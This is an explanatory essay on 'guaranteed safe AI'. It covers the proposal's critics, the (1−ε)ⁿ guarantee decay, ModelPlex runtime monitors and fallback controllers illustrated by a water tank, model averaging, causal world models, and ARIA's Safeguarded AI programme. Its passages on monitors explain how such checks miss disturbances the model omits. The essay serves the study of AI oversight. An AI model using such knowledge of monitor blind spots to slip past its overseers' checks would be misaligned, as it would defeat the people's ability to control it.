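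Dickson's objection about biology is harder to answer. One of the proposal's examples is a system that checks DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to people would require simulating a human body. In 2022, researchers working at the limits of the technology simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and nobody could measure the starting state of each one.

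Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. Someone who wants to screen out dangerous viruses could refuse to make any virus with a protein that might let it into a human cell, without having to predict how often a patient will cough. This rule over-approximates danger, so it would also block some useful gene therapies.

Ammann is right that a safety question can be far narrower than a full prediction. But the rule is sound only for harm that begins when a virus enters a human cell. Dickson had already pointed out that DNA can do harm in other ways, and a model that covered only this route would omit them, just as the model at Thule omitted the moon. Someone would also have to show that the method for predicting how proteins bind never misses a dangerous protein.

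Human behaviour is even harder to model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave feedback on the paper, doubts that anyone can build over-approximations of complex systems that are both sound and useful. Another critic asked what one would look like for human psychology. People can't walk at 50 metres per second, but nobody knows a comparable limit on how a reader might respond to a chatbot's advice. A model that allows every reaction can't be used to prove any advice harmless, but excluding a reaction requires being sure that no reader will ever have it.

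Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. Ammann accepts that the method does not suit chatbots, and recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists already understand well. This range of uses is narrower than in the original proposal, whose examples included household robots and a system that gives medical advice.

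Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite powerful general-purpose AI to argue that the world needs it. The complaint is fair for the examples involving people. He also thinks that anyone who really had a guarantee would not need a runtime monitor. That point is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor can test whether it is. He says a working demonstration would change his mind.

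### Whether it helps to state an assumption

More generally, the authors reply to their critics that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". This is true, but the relocation argument is about how hard the assumptions are to check, and writing an assumption down doesn't necessarily make it easier to check.

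Writing assumptions down helped with Mobileye's safe-distance formula and Chapar's assumption about its network, which people could check by reading them. The taxi network trained on shortest routes depended on an unstated condition, which people discovered only through the detour tests. A written assumption is easier to check when it is a number or a plain statement that people can compare with something in the world.

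Omissions such as the moon at Thule are different, because every explicit model depends on the unwritten assumption that nothing outside it matters. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes the same difficulty in safety engineering. Developers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for, and if they draw it too small, their safety argument omits some of the risks.

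Dalrymple and colleagues also expect a world model to be simpler than the AI system's behaviour in many domains. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. This is a good reason to doubt the equal-difficulty reading, though they say only experience can show where it applies. Describing how a hospital ward works would take far more rules than describing chess.

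"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would be evidence that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The theorem on agents' world models gives this some support, but a network may contain an accurate model that nobody can read.

### A guarantee that weakens with every step

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how doubt about a model can enter the guarantee. Suppose people have reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, for n steps. If the verifier has proved that a policy is safe according to the model, the chance that it is safe in the world is at least

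(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in ten thousand and n at 10,000, this gives

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So a model that is right 99.99 percent of the time at each step supports a guarantee of only 37 percent over 10,000 steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes that many steps in less than 17 minutes. A 99 percent guarantee over the same period would require ε to be about one in a million.

The true chance of safety could be much higher than 37 percent, because the formula treats every error in the model as a disaster. The formula is valid if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If one in ten thousand is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee depends on how the errors are related. If no run ever has two errors, every run of 10,000 steps might contain exactly one, and the guarantee falls to zero. If all the errors come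 from a single flaw, so that the model is either right or wrong throughout a run, the guarantee is 99.99 percent.

Real flaws often have no effect until particular conditions arise. The model at Thule lacked the moon from the first day, but the omission didn't matter until the moon rose through the radar's beams. An estimate of ε based on the days before would have given no warning.

One way to estimate ε is to compare the model's predictions with the world and count the errors. By the 3/n rule from the driving tests, 3 million steps without an error would give 95 percent confidence that ε is below one in a million. At ten steps a second, this test would take about three and a half days, but it would support a 99 percent guarantee for only 17 minutes. In general, a 99 percent guarantee requires an error-free test about 300 times as long as the period it covers, so a one-year guarantee would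 require about 300 years of testing.

Testing the behaviour directly would take just as long, since 300 runs without an accident would show that fewer than one run in a hundred ends in an accident. The equal-difficulty reading is therefore correct if people can learn ε only by watching the whole model. They can do better if they can test its parts separately, as engineers do with brakes, or pool observations from many machines. A thousand machines could collect 300 years of data in less than four months. The data would also remain useful after the developers replaced the AI system, if the new one operated under similar conditions.

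The authors suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next one. With the same ε, the guarantee for 100 steps is 99 percent. But after a hundred such periods it is back to 37 percent, unless people have used what they observed along the way to improve the model.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong. The monitor needs a trustworthy backup to hand control to, because nobody can safely switch off a car's controller while the car is moving. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed at Carnegie Mellon University, derives a monitor from the same model that the proof uses.

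One of their examples is a water tank. Suppose the tank is 100 centimetres deep. Once a second, a controller reads the level x and sets the net flow f, in centimetres per second, to any value from −1 (drain open, inlet closed) to 100 − x. In the model, the level changes by f each second, so it can rise by at most 100 − x before the next reading, and the tank never overflows.

ModelPlex turns this model into a test of two successive readings. If x is the old level, x′ the new one and t the time between them, the monitor checks that

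−1 ≤ f ≤ 100 − x, 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 and x′ = x + ft

These conditions mean that the controller stayed within its limits and acted on time, and that the water behaved as the model predicts. As long as they hold, the safety proof applies to what the real tank has done so far, even if a neural network set the flow. When one fails, a simple fallback controller closes the inlet and opens the drain.

Now suppose that rain, which the model leaves out, adds 1 centimetre per second. At a level of 90, the controller sets f to 4. The model predicts 94, the sensor reads 95, and the fallback takes over. The drain removes water as fast as the rain adds it, so the level stays at 95. But if the level were 97 and the controller set f to 3, the water would reach 101 before the next reading, so the tank would overflow before the monitor detected the error.

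ModelPlex can also check a command before the controller carries it out, and the check can leave room for a disturbance. If the designers know that rain never adds more than 1 centimetre per second, they can limit f to 99 − x. The tank then can't overflow before the monitor detects the rain. But if the rain adds 2 centimetres per second, the drain can't keep up, and the fallback fails too. The designers therefore have to know in advance how heavy the rain can get, just as the warehouse's engineers have to know how fast people move. Because real sensors aren't exact, the monitor also has to tolerate small differences between the measurements and the model, and the designers have to leave extra room for them.

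Ammann favours designs in which the monitor checks only whether the fallback could still return the system to safety. The verifier then has to look just a few steps ahead, so a small ε per step matters less. This works well for a tank or a vehicle, but not for an action that nobody can undo, such as releasing a virus or publishing a secret, because the first observation that contradicts the model may be the harm itself. A monitor also gives no warning of errors that do not yet affect its measurements, as in the bursting example.

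*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that safety filters, which block dangerous actions one at a time, provide only local protection. For example, the tank's fallback could protect the tank by flooding the field next to it. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes a wider range of responses when current evidence doesn't support the proof's assumptions. The system might revise its model, gather more data with its sensors, hand the decision to someone else or decline to act. Declining to act does little harm for a grid schedule or a DNA order, but a car on a motorway still needs a working fallback.

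### Averaging over many models

Another way to allow for a wrong model is to use many models at once. In Bayesian inference, each model starts with a weight that reflects how plausible people find it. Each observation multiplies that weight by the probability the model gave to the observation. People then average the models' predictions in proportion to their weights. If a model with 5 percent of the weight predicts a 20 percent chance of an accident, the average is at least 1 percent, even if every other model gives an accident zero probability.

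Dalrymple and colleagues write that, in theory, this solves the problem of learned models that are confidently wrong in new situations. Computing the exact weights usually takes far too long, but researchers can approximate them with neural networks or by sampling, and the approximation improves with more computing power. But even exact weights can mislead if none of the models is right.

Suppose a pump fails on 5 percent of days, but people have only two models of it, which they weight equally at first. One predicts failure on 1 percent of days and the other on 20 percent. After 200 days with 10 failures, the weights favour the first model by about 37,000 to 1, so the second model, which erred on the side of caution, has almost no influence. The weighted average now predicts failure on almost exactly 1 percent of days, a fifth of the true rate, and more data of the same kind would only shift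 more weight to the first model.

A simple check would show that both models are wrong, because if the first model were right, the chance of 10 or more failures in 200 days would be less than one in ten thousand. The check would not show what the models are missing. People could reserve some weight for "a model nobody has thought of", but they couldn't use the data to adjust that weight properly, because an unknown model gives no probability to any observation.

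The check also requires data about the relevant danger. If both models leave out floods and no flood has occurred, they may pass every test. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* likewise warns that calibrating probabilities cannot by itself resolve structural problems.

### Causal models at York

Researchers at the University of York study what a world model must contain before engineers can base a safety argument on it. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that good prediction is not enough. Suppose drivers slow down in fog, so traffic recordings contain few crashes in fog. A model that has learned only correlations might predict that fog is safe, and a car that relied on it would not slow down. For a safety argument, engineers need to know what would happen if visibility fell and everything else stayed the same.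 They also need an explicit statement of the model's assumptions and the limits within which it holds, which most learned world models do not provide.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes using structural causal models, in which an equation gives each quantity in terms of its direct causes. To find the effect of fog on a car, an engineer sets the visibility directly and recalculates everything that depends on it. The York researchers combine such equations with probabilities and written safety constraints, and use driving examples to show how engineers could trace hazards and derive requirements from them. The equations make a model more useful for this purpose, but an engineer can still leave out a cause.

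The data that go into a model may also be wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that AI models use sensor data to keep a readable description of the surroundings up to date. If the vision system misses a pedestrian, the description will omit the pedestrian too. The paper therefore recommends treating such descriptions as "assurance boundaries rather than unquestionable ground truth".

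### ARIA's change of course

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build international support for deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams across the UK were to develop methods for quantitative guarantees. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a group of theorists whose task is to create modelling languages that can "soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains.

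In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialized machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and that ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants. ARIA moved the money to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs.

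ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat interface. This would have reduced the risk only if developers kept the most dangerous AI off the open market, and ARIA concluded that they had not. Ammann, who had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director, added in a new statement of the programme's aims, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

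These reasons do not include difficulty in validating world models, so the change is not an admission that the critics were right. But it has moved the programme towards software, where models are easiest to check. For climate science, epidemiology and similar fields, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving models correct to proving them consistent. She also writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". That is close to the relocation argument, but Ammann treats it as a reason to build better auditing tools, which would look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples and flag them for people.

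The work on software has a precedent in an earlier American military research programme. Attackers spent a long time trying to break into systems with formally verified components, including a helicopter with people on board, and the components withstood the attacks. The method did not spread because the proofs were expensive to write, but AI agents are now reducing that cost. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work to contain AI agents and to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices.

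Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration has not yet been met outside software. One of the remaining physical projects concerns the supply of medicines. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains, and begun building and testing tools with companies. As of November 2026, ARIA's account of the programme did not include a finished case in which an AI system ran a physical process under a proved guarantee.
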